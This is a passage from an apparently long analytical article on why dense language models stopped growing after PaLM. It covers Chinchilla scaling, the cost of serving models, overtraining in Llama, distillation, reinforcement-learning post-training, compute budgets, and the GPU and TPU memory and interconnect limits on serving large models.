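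Frontier training runs probably passed that point in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the formula gives about 645 billion parameters. GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If training compute had grown from GPT-3's level at the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI measured, it would have crossed the threshold between May and November 2023.

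The uncertainty about the ratio makes the date less exact. At 4 tokens per parameter, the crossing comes at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around September 2022 on the slower growth rate. At 40 tokens per parameter, it comes at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around May 2024. By 2025 the choice of ratio no longer matters much to the conclusion, because even at 40 tokens per parameter, Grok 4's compute corresponds to about 1.4 trillion parameters.

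A shortage of text does not explain why the prediction failed either. Training 2 trillion parameters at the 20-to-1 ratio takes 39 trillion tokens, more than twice what Kimi K2 or Trinity Large was trained on. But the 15.5 to 17 trillion tokens used for those two models are enough for 775 to 850 billion parameters, which is still well above PaLM. If developers ran out of text while their compute kept growing, the loss formula implies that the extra compute would be best used on more parameters.

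### How developers responded

The Chinchilla paper came too late to affect PaLM, which Google released the following month. PaLM was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 1.7.

The clearest sign of a change is PaLM 2, released in May 2023, which Google described as smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute. The number of training tokens must therefore have grown by a larger factor than the number of parameters shrank. Under Kaplan's law, a developer with more compute should always build a larger model, so PaLM 2 went against it. Under Chinchilla's law, the best model for any budget between PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the threshold of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is smaller than PaLM.

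According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 team replicated the result that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate, and the DeepMind findings informed the scaling of Google's Gemini models. Google did not publish PaLM 2's parameter count or training set size, so outsiders can't check how close it came to 20 tokens per parameter. Wanting a model that was cheaper to serve would also have pushed Google towards a smaller one, and the public description doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

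Pearce and Song also credit the paper with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more data, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the same shift of attention from model size to training tokens. Meta ran its own version of the scaling experiments before choosing 405 billion parameters for Llama 3.1.

The dense models of 2025 and 2026 fit the law less well. Mistral Medium 3.5, at 128 billion parameters, would be compute-optimal for a run of about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Google used to train PaLM four years earlier. Cohere's Command A, at 111 billion, corresponds to about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Either these developers had smaller training budgets than Google had in 2022, or they chose to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-to-1 ratio is no reason to avoid this, because it is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training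 budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

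## Serving costs and reasoning after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

A developer trains a model once but uses compute to serve it every time someone uses it. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter leaves out serving compute, which can exceed training compute. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* converts that to 36 trillion a year, when developers were training their models on something like 10 trillion tokens. Serving a model takes more compute than training it once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If OpenAI had sent all that traffic through one such model, a year of serving would therefore have taken about 20% more compute than the training run.

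### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it is trained on more text. Training a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal split calls for is known as overtraining. An overtrained model costs more to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss but less to run, so whether overtraining saves money overall depends on how many tokens the model will process after release.

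Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues, who were at Databricks MosaicML, fixed the loss and looked for the parameters N and training tokens D that minimise the compute for training and serving together:

**6ND + 2NS**

S is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The condition for the minimum follows from what each change costs. Adding 1% more parameters raises the whole bill by 1%, since every token in training and in use passes through them. Adding 1% more training tokens raises only the training part. More text is therefore the cheaper way to lower the loss, and increasingly so as S grows. With the same loss formula as before, the best model satisfies

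**αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β**

If the model is never served, S is zero and the equation reduces to the Chinchilla condition. If the model processes three times as many tokens in serving as in training, the factor in brackets is 2, and the optimum shifts towards fewer parameters and more training text. The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

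Sardana and colleagues also did the calculation in dollars, because a FLOP spent on serving usually costs more than a FLOP spent on training. A chip can read a prompt at close to its training speed, but it writes an answer one token at a time and spends most of that time waiting for memory. They assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts, and 1% in writing answers. They used rental prices for Nvidia A100 GPUs and assumed requests of 70 tokens and answers of 215.

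| Compute-optimal model to match | Tokens served | Size that needs least compute | Compute saved | Cheapest size in dollars | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.2 trillion | 5.4 billion | 2.6% | 2.9 billion | 34% |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 16% | 8.6 billion | 58% |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion | 12% | 21.5 billion | 54% |

At 10 trillion served tokens, the best replacement for the 30-billion-parameter model falls to 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much text, and the compute saving rises to 28%.

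The dollar figures depend heavily on the 1% assumption, the bottom of the range Sardana and colleagues cite. It applies when a chip handles few requests at once. A service with heavy traffic can process many requests together and get well above 1%, so the last two columns probably overstate the case for small models. The analysis also assumes that developers know demand in advance and that demand depends only on quality. A smaller model answers faster and may attract more use, which would favour it further.

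### A worked example with the refitted constants

Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, which imply about 60 training tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted those constants, and their values give a more believable starting point. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal model of 100 billion parameters trains on 1.8 trillion tokens and has a predicted loss of 1.958. The table shows the cheapest way to reach that loss as the number of served tokens rises.

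| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Training tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion | 1.8 trillion | 18 | 1.09 × 10²⁴ | – |
| 1.8 trillion (equal to the original training tokens) | 75 billion | 2.5 trillion | 33 | 1.12 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| 5.4 trillion (three times) | 59 billion | 3.5 trillion | 59 | 1.23 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
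| 18 trillion (ten times) | 44 billion | 5.8 trillion | 132 | 1.53 × 10²⁴ | 34% |

A developer who expects to serve ten times the original training tokens should thus build a model less than half the compute-optimal size and spend 41% more on training it. These percentages hold for a starting model of any size, as long as served tokens are counted in multiples of its training tokens. OpenAI's 36 trillion served tokens against 10 trillion training tokens is a ratio of 3.6, for which the best size is 57% of the compute-optimal one. If a serving FLOP cost ten times as much as a training FLOP, which is somewhat less than the dollar assumptions above imply, the best size would be about a third of the compute-optimal one.

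Training on more text does not reduce the A/N^α penalty for having too few parameters, so in this example no model below about 15 billion parameters could match the 100-billion-parameter one.

### Whether small models keep learning

The Chinchilla experiments mostly stopped at about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the last row of the table is already past that. To test longer training, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the end of every series. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading rose as the loss fell, so the extra training improved the models in ways users would notice.

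However, when Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary token ratios, it overestimated how much the long runs would improve. Only the smallest model was trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and no version of the formula fitted that model well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's own data well but predicts larger runs from smaller ones poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute widens.

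Both results suggest that the best sizes in the worked example are somewhat too small. The direction of the effect does not depend on the exact constants, because it comes from the 2NS term, which is present for any loss curve.

### LLaMA and Llama 3 70B

Meta had put the idea into practice before Sardana and colleagues published their paper. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, criticised Chinchilla's objective for leaving out serving, and aimed for the best performance at various serving budgets by training on more tokens than usual. Chinchilla's ratio gives 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

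LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the 6ND formula, it took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, and it needs one thirteenth of the arithmetic per token. The 65-billion version, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly matched PaLM, a model eight times its size, scoring higher on most tests of common sense and slightly lower on exam questions. This largest LLaMA trained on 21 tokens per parameter, which is close to compute-optimal, and the smallest trained on about 150, so in early 2023 Meta was overtraining only its smaller models.

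By 2024, Meta was overtraining its large models as well as its small ones, meaning that it trained them on more tokens than was compute-optimal. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion in 2024. This raised the number of tokens per parameter from 29 to 214 and took 7.5 times the training compute. By the rule N = √(C/120), where N is the number of parameters and C is training compute in FLOP, the compute used for Llama 3 70B could have trained a compute-optimal model of about 230 billion parameters.

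According to a rough estimate from the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as Llama 3 70B would have about 186 billion parameters and take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it uses 62% less compute per token served, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI was generating that many every four months in early 2024. Meta gives its weights away and so doesn't pay for most of the serving, but outsiders are more likely to adopt a model they can afford to run, and Touvron and colleagues had advertised that LLaMA-13B fits on a single GPU.

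The two Llama models also differ in their data and design details, so the gain in quality cannot be attributed to the extra tokens alone. The comparison matters for the plateau because a large developer multiplied its training compute without changing the size of a main model.

### Altman's remarks in April 2023

Sam Altman told an event at MIT in April 2023 that he thought the industry was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before and, for the first time, had not published a parameter count. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, Altman wanted to focus on how fast capability was rising, and was happy for the gains to come from models with fewer parameters or from several small models working together. The Decoder's *Large language models* reports that he compared parameter counts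 to chip clock speeds, which manufacturers competed on in the 1990s and 2000s but which later became almost irrelevant even as chips improved. He also acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising.

Altman did not name serving costs as a reason. Meyer repeated a suggestion by the news site VentureBeat that cost was probably behind the remarks, but Meyer's own example, a reported $100 million for GPT-4, was a training cost. Altman's remarks are good evidence that by early 2023 OpenAI no longer regarded parameter count as the goal. They are weaker evidence than LLaMA's stated aim of why models stopped growing. OpenAI also later trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

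### Erdil's list of causes

By the end of 2024 the models that companies were offering seemed to be shrinking. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, estimated that the leading closed models had become several times smaller than GPT-4, and gave four main reasons:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, well beyond what developers had planned for, and made overtraining worthwhile.
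- Developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's.
- Developers began to get better answers by having models reason at length before replying.
- Developers began to train on text that other models had generated.

He also described distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match a large one, as another way to get more out of small models. Developers could switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's only once, but the other methods continued to matter after 2024.

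### Reasoning models and longer answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before answering. Erdil gives the example of a model that writes ten reasoning tokens for each token it shows. For a 1,500-token question with a 500-token answer, reasoning raises the total the model processes from 2,000 tokens to 7,000. The number it has to write, which is the slow part, rises from 500 to 5,500. Erdil points out that developers used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. A user waiting for thousands of hidden tokens needs it to run many times faster, and smaller models run faster.

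Reasoning also gives developers a second way to improve results without a bigger model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) described this tradeoff before reasoning models were common. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more compute per task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score as the larger-scale models (1.6 million versus 111,300).

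That exchange saves training compute but makes serving more expensive, so it is a poor choice for a heavily used model. If both kinds of model in the MIRI example were compute-optimal, the one trained with less compute would have about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times the tokens would take about 4.5 times the compute per answer. The exchange makes sense when a developer is short of training compute or time, or when only a few of its users need the hardest answers.

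### Distillation and synthetic data

Overtraining requires a lot of text. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model released in 2025, lists about 40 trillion training tokens, among the largest figures any developer has documented. Training a dense model of PaLM's size on that many tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a quarter of Grok 4's estimated compute. A developer with Grok 4's compute who wants a model no larger than PaLM has to use the rest for something other than training once on more text.

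Distillation is one way to lower serving costs. In its simplest form, a developer uses a large model to write high-quality examples and trains a small model on them. In more complex forms, the small model also learns from the large model's internal values and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Erdil thought it likely that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both distilled, though neither company had confirmed it.

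If he is right, a company's largest model is not necessarily one that it sells. A developer can train one very large model, use it as a teacher and release only the student. Distillation is therefore a reason to expect that some companies trained larger models that outsiders could not see.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written for training, works in a similar way but can take far more compute per token. Suppose a model with 10N parameters writes text to train a model with N parameters. Writing each token takes 2 × 10N = 20N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, for a total of 26N, over four times the compute needed to train on a token from the web. If the developer keeps only one generated token in ten, the total is 206N. Erdil argues that a developer can therefore use far more compute without changing the model's size or the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

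### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2025 models are the clearest example of compute shifting away from model size. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released in February. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

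Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the main pass over the training text, and post-training then adjusts the model to be useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good grades. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allow a developer to cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million.

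OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much total compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it did neither because post-training at that scale was not ready. Post-training at that scale takes many experiments and specially prepared data, and experiments on a big model are slower and more expensive because the model has to work through each task before it can learn from it. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

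Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs contributed. If they had been the main concern, OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it. But serving costs can't have been trivial for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a personal website, lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices.

There is little sign that scaling itself failed with GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the trend from Meta's eight Llama 3 text models from 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or slightly above it. On this account, companies stopped making models larger because other parts of training offered the same improvement for much less money.

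A shortage of chips also discouraged larger pre-training runs. Another hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would use around half of them for three months. The company needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect anyone to complete a new 10²⁷ FLOP pre-training run before 2027.

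A simple estimate suggests that reinforcement learning can offer large gains for little compute only for a short time. Epoch AI cites a tenfold increase in post-training compute every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training takes as much compute as tripling pre-training, so developers have much less incentive to keep pre-training small. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year. Of all the causes since 2023, the low compute needs of reinforcement learning are therefore probably the most temporary.

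### How developers divide compute between training and serving

If serving costs are limiting model size, they should account for a large part of what developers spend. The available figures come mostly from press reports and leaked accounts, and they mix up different kinds of spending.

For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on serving and $1 billion on research compute whose cost the company spreads over several years. Serving was therefore between a quarter and a third of the total, depending on how the last item is counted. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on serving, so serving was 40% of the two combined. It inferred the serving figure from a reported profit margin. Epoch AI also assumed 40% for OpenAI during the months when GPT-5 was its main model,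 when serving cost about $4 billion, and Transformer mentions another estimate of 44%. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on audited accounts that show $19 billion of spending on research and development. That figure includes salaries, so it can't be compared directly with the compute estimates.

The share of compute going to serving seems to have risen between 2024 and 2025, but it was still below half. Epoch AI had predicted something close to this, arguing that spending on training and serving should settle near parity. It reasoned that a developer can usually trade training compute for serving compute at about the same rate in percentage terms, so whenever one bill is ten times the other, increasing the smaller tenfold and cutting the larger tenfold would save a lot of money.

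But most of the compute on the training side goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small part of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share is about 12% excluding its video models, close to OpenAI's share. If final runs took 12% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, they cost roughly $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, and serving cost three or four times as much.

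Under the refitted formula, a ratio that high is efficient only for a model that has about a quarter of the parameters of the compute-optimal model it replaces and is trained on 13 to 21 times as much text. Matching a compute-optimal model with 400 billion parameters this way would take roughly 100 trillion tokens or more, over twice what Llama 4 Scout was trained on. OpenAI had good reason to want smaller models in 2024 but probably couldn't make them as small as it wanted by overtraining alone, which fits its interest in distillation and reinforcement learning.

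The evidence for 2026 on the split between training and serving is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its research, reports that the world's capacity for serving AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A May analysis on the same list found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, three times its 2025 budget. Demand for serving is evidently still rising quickly, but spending on training is rising too.

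### Whether serving demand sets a ceiling on size

Serving costs lower the best model size for a given quality, but they do not fix it at a particular number, because the compute-optimal size doubles each time training compute quadruples. Starting from a model that serves as many tokens as it trained on, keeping the served model the same size through one doubling would require the ratio of served tokens to the compute-optimal model's training tokens to rise from 1 to about 20. Canceling a second doubling would require a ratio of about 3,700. No amount of traffic could cancel a third, because the formula reaches its floor first.

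Demand for served tokens is not growing fast enough to stop the best model size from growing. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and served tokens grow 4.6-fold, the growth rate of capacity for agents. Starting from OpenAI's early 2024 ratio of serving to training, the best size then falls from 57% to 46% of the compute-optimal size over a year. The compute-optimal size doubles over that year, so the best size still grows by about 60%, or about 70% if a FLOP of serving costs ten times as much as a FLOP of training. On these numbers, heavy use causes a large one-time reduction in model size and slows growth afterwards, and the largest dense models should have been growing again by 2025.

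Erdil reached a similar view by looking at hardware. He argued that if two models of different sizes get the same serving budget, the larger one gains more as the budget rises, because the smaller one may lose track of long texts or lack the pattern recognition that harder problems need. Cheaper chips let the same money buy more computation, so they raise the best size. Under the formula, if chips deliver four times as much arithmetic per dollar, a developer can double the parameters, the training tokens and the tokens served without spending more. Erdil also thought that demand would grow more slowly than it had in the rush after GPT-4, and he expected sizes to stop shrinking.

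The second of those expectations looks doubtful given the 2026 figures, since a shortage of serving capacity leaves developers less room for large models even when chips get cheaper. His argument about hardware holds up better, but it implies only that the best size should rise at some point, without a date, and it applies only to active parameters.

Serving demand is a weaker explanation for the original halt, which began before ChatGPT. PaLM came out in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and the developers who trained nothing larger that summer did not yet know how much demand was coming. Popular models were already processing billions of tokens a day in 2021. At 1 billion tokens a day, a year of serving GPT-3 would have used about 40% as much compute as training it, which was enough to plan for but too little to stop growth. Serving demand explains the period from 2023 much better.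 Meta put its reasons in writing, then kept its 70-billion-parameter model the same size while training it on several times as much text. OpenAI and Anthropic spent several times as much on serving as their final training runs likely cost.

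## Accelerator memory and bandwidth, 2022 to 2026

A chip that is writing an answer spends most of its time waiting for data, either from its own memory or from the other chips that share the model. A bigger model means more data and more chips, so hardware could have stopped dense models from growing even if developers had been willing to pay for the arithmetic. It sets three separate limits:

- **Capacity.** The weights have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that serve the model.
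- **Bandwidth.** The chips have to read the weights out of that memory each time they write a token.
- **Interconnect.** Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results several times in every layer.

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast any hardware could generate text, models these limits separately and adds arithmetic as a fourth. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory and interconnect are the main bottlenecks in generating text, and that chip designers can add arithmetic capacity relatively easily.

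### A 405-billion-parameter model on eight H100s

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest dense model that any developer has fully trained since PaLM. When Meta released it, the standard server held eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nvidia lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth for each H100, so the server has 640 GB of memory and can read it at 26.8 TB/s.

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 810 GB and does not fit on one server. Dell Technologies' *Running Llama 3.1 405B models on Dell PowerEdge XE9680* and SGLang's *Run Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to a popular serving program, both recommend joining two servers over a network. At 8 bits, the model takes up 405 GB and fits on one server with 235 GB to spare.

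Because the model is dense, the GPUs have to read all 405 GB to generate one token. At 26.8 TB/s this takes about 15 ms, which limits each user to about 66 tokens per second. Spreading the 16-bit version over two servers doesn't change this, because both the data and the bandwidth double. The arithmetic takes only 0.05 ms, since one token needs 810 billion FLOP and eight H100s can do about 16 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. With a single user, the GPUs would be calculating for about 0.3% of the time.

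Real services are slower than that limit. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that GPUs sustain about 75% of their advertised bandwidth, which would lower the limit to 50 tokens per second. Snowflake, a data company that has optimised the model for its own service, advertises under 70 ms per token, or at least 14 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding produces more than one token per read. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones that agree with its own probabilities. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a typical rate, drafts of four give about three tokens per read. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token. The limit of 66 tokens per second therefore applies only when the model generates one token at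 a time.

### Batching and the key-value cache

Servers make better use of their GPUs by batching, which means generating the next token for many users in the same step. The GPUs then read each weight once for the whole batch instead of once per user. But nobody gets a token until the read is finished, so batching can't make any one user's answer arrive faster.

Each user's conversation also takes up memory. Attention needs information about all the earlier tokens, and to avoid recomputing it the server stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of those tokens in each layer. The GPUs read this key-value cache every time they generate a token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size for Llama 3.1 405B as 516 KB per token, so a 2,000-token conversation takes up about 1 GB.

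The table shows both effects for the 8-bit model on eight H100s, with 2,000 tokens of context per user. It uses the advertised bandwidth and Erdil's rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, and leaves out communication between GPUs.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 406 GB | 15.2 ms | 66 | $67 |
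| 32 | 438 GB | 16.3 ms | 61 | $2.27 |
| 100 | 508 GB | 19.0 ms | 53 | $0.84 |
| 200 | 611 GB | 22.8 ms | 44 | $0.51 |

Serving 200 users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 130 but makes each answer a third slower. Memory runs out at about 227 users, when the GPUs' arithmetic units are still idle half the time.

Memory capacity therefore limits batch size as well as model size. Erdil argues that this limit rarely matters on Nvidia hardware, because reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes about 24 ms. A service that generates more than about 41 tokens per second for each user cannot read the full memory for every token, so extra memory would not help it. His argument is about fast services, though, and a slower, cheaper one could use the extra memory to serve more users at once.

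When conversations reach 100,000 tokens each, the same server has room for only four users, and the cost rises to about $25 per million tokens. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. When it handles more than seven conversations of that length at once, the GPUs spend more time reading the cache than reading the weights.

The size of a model's key-value cache depends more on how its attention works than on its parameter count. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327 KB of cache per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 5.6 times as many parameters, but its cache is only 1.6 times as large. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, compresses its cache to 70 KB per token. Long contexts make every model expensive to serve, but they give developers little reason to prefer a smaller one.

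### Why MoE models still read most of their weights

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them. With a single user, the GPUs need to read only those eight, but a batch of users calls on many different experts. If tokens choose independently and evenly, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts that a batch of b tokens uses:

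**1 − (1 − 1/s)^b**

Here s, the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, is 32 for DeepSeek-V3. The share is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens, 96% for 100 and over 99.9% for 250. Erdil estimates that an efficient service for this model would batch about 247 users, so it would read nearly all the weights at every step.

DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits, 1.7 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B's, but the model needs about one-eleventh of the arithmetic per token. Sparsity therefore saves a great deal of arithmetic but hardly any memory traffic in a busy service, and it takes a much bigger batch to keep the chips occupied. In the time an H100 takes to read a model's weights, it can do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens if the model is dense and about 5,400 if it is DeepSeek-V3.

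A personal computer with one user gets the full benefit. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion total and 21 billion active parameters, generates nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with a suitable chip. They also report that dense models of about 70 billion parameters usually generate fewer than ten on similar hardware.

For a large service, the total number of parameters determines memory traffic in both dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. If memory were the main obstacle to large models, it should have limited MoE models about as much as dense models of the same total size.

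### The cost of splitting a model across chips

Adding chips gives a model more memory and bandwidth, but the chips then have to communicate. When several GPUs share a matrix, each multiplies its own part, and they add up their partial results before the next multiplication can begin. A standard transformer layer needs about four of these exchanges. Each exchange moves little data but takes a minimum amount of time, and the wait grows with the number of chips.

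Erdil calculated the maximum speed of several models on H100s, assuming a network with delays but unlimited bandwidth. PaLM at 16 bits per weight would run fastest on 79 GPUs, at 86 tokens per second. By his formula, each token would take about 11.6 ms, of which the GPUs would spend about 4 ms reading weights and more than 7 ms waiting for messages. An 80th GPU would add more communication time than it saved in reading time.

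The formula implies, as a rule of thumb, that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model with four times the parameters runs about half as fast. Google's measurements fit this well. The best times for the 8-billion, 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM were about 4, 13 and 32 ms per token.

The rule also explains why more bandwidth helps less than expected. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less for short texts. Groq's chips, which use very fast on-chip memory, each have up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, but the fastest Groq services were only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia ones. Bandwidth matters more for long texts because of the key-value cache.

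The largest penalty comes when a model no longer fits in one server. Each GPU in an H100 server can receive data at 450 GB/s from the other GPUs in that server, but at only about 50 GB/s from other servers. In Erdil's estimates for Llama 3.1 405B with speculative decoding, the 8-bit version runs best on eight GPUs and costs $1.31 per million tokens at 61 tokens per second. The 16-bit version runs best on 23 GPUs, in at least three servers, and costs $7.33 per million tokens at 71 tokens per second. Halving the precision of Llama 3 70B, which fits in one or two servers either way, cuts its cost by slightly less than half. Much of the fivefold difference for the larger model is therefore probably due to communication between servers, and some of it is due to the higher speed.

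Network bandwidth also limits the speed of MoE models, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit for DeepSeek-V3 when each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending each token's data to nine experts (eight chosen and one that every token uses) and back takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s link. They double that time for each layer because two batches take turns computing and communicating. Over 61 layers this takes 14.8 ms, or 67 tokens per second, almost exactly the limit that memory bandwidth sets for Llama 3.1 405B on one server. With 900 GB/s links the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second, though nobody had tested that figure.

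Even so, splitting an MoE model across chips creates less traffic between them than splitting a dense one. Each token uses only a few experts however many chips there are, so adding chips hardly increases the traffic. Erdil's efficient set-up for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 GPUs and generates 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million, which is faster and slightly cheaper than the dense 405B on a single server. His speed exceeds DeepSeek's limit of 67 tokens per second because he assumes speculative decoding and only about five tokens per GPU at a time.

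### PaLM 540B on 64 TPU chips

Google published the most direct evidence that hardware could handle large dense models in November 2022, seven months after it released PaLM. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes running the 540-billion-parameter model on 64 of Google's TPU v4 accelerators. Each chip has about 34 GB of memory and 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, so the 64 chips together had about 2.2 TB and 77 TB/s. Stored at 8 bits each, the weights took up only a quarter of that memory, and the team noticed no loss of quality.

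| Setting | Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast replies | 64 | 28.5 ms | 35 | 14% |
| Low cost | 512 | 94 ms | 11 | 33% |

In the fast setting, PaLM could read a 64-token message, use 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation and write a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds, much faster than a person reads. The low-cost setting was about a third as fast and cost roughly 42% as much per token.

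Pope and colleagues depended on two features of PaLM's design. All its attention heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache much smaller. With ordinary attention, a model of more than 500 billion parameters serving 512 users with 2,048 tokens each would need a 3 TB cache, three times the size of its 16-bit weights. PaLM also runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, which saves an exchange between chips in every layer. Running them one after the other, as is usual, was 14% slower in their tests.

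These results suggest that neither memory nor bandwidth stopped dense models from growing beyond PaLM's size. A trillion-parameter dense model would also have fit on the same 64 chips at 8 bits. By the square-root rule, it would take about 39 ms per token on a suitable number of chips, or 26 tokens per second, which would have been fast enough for a chatbot in 2022.

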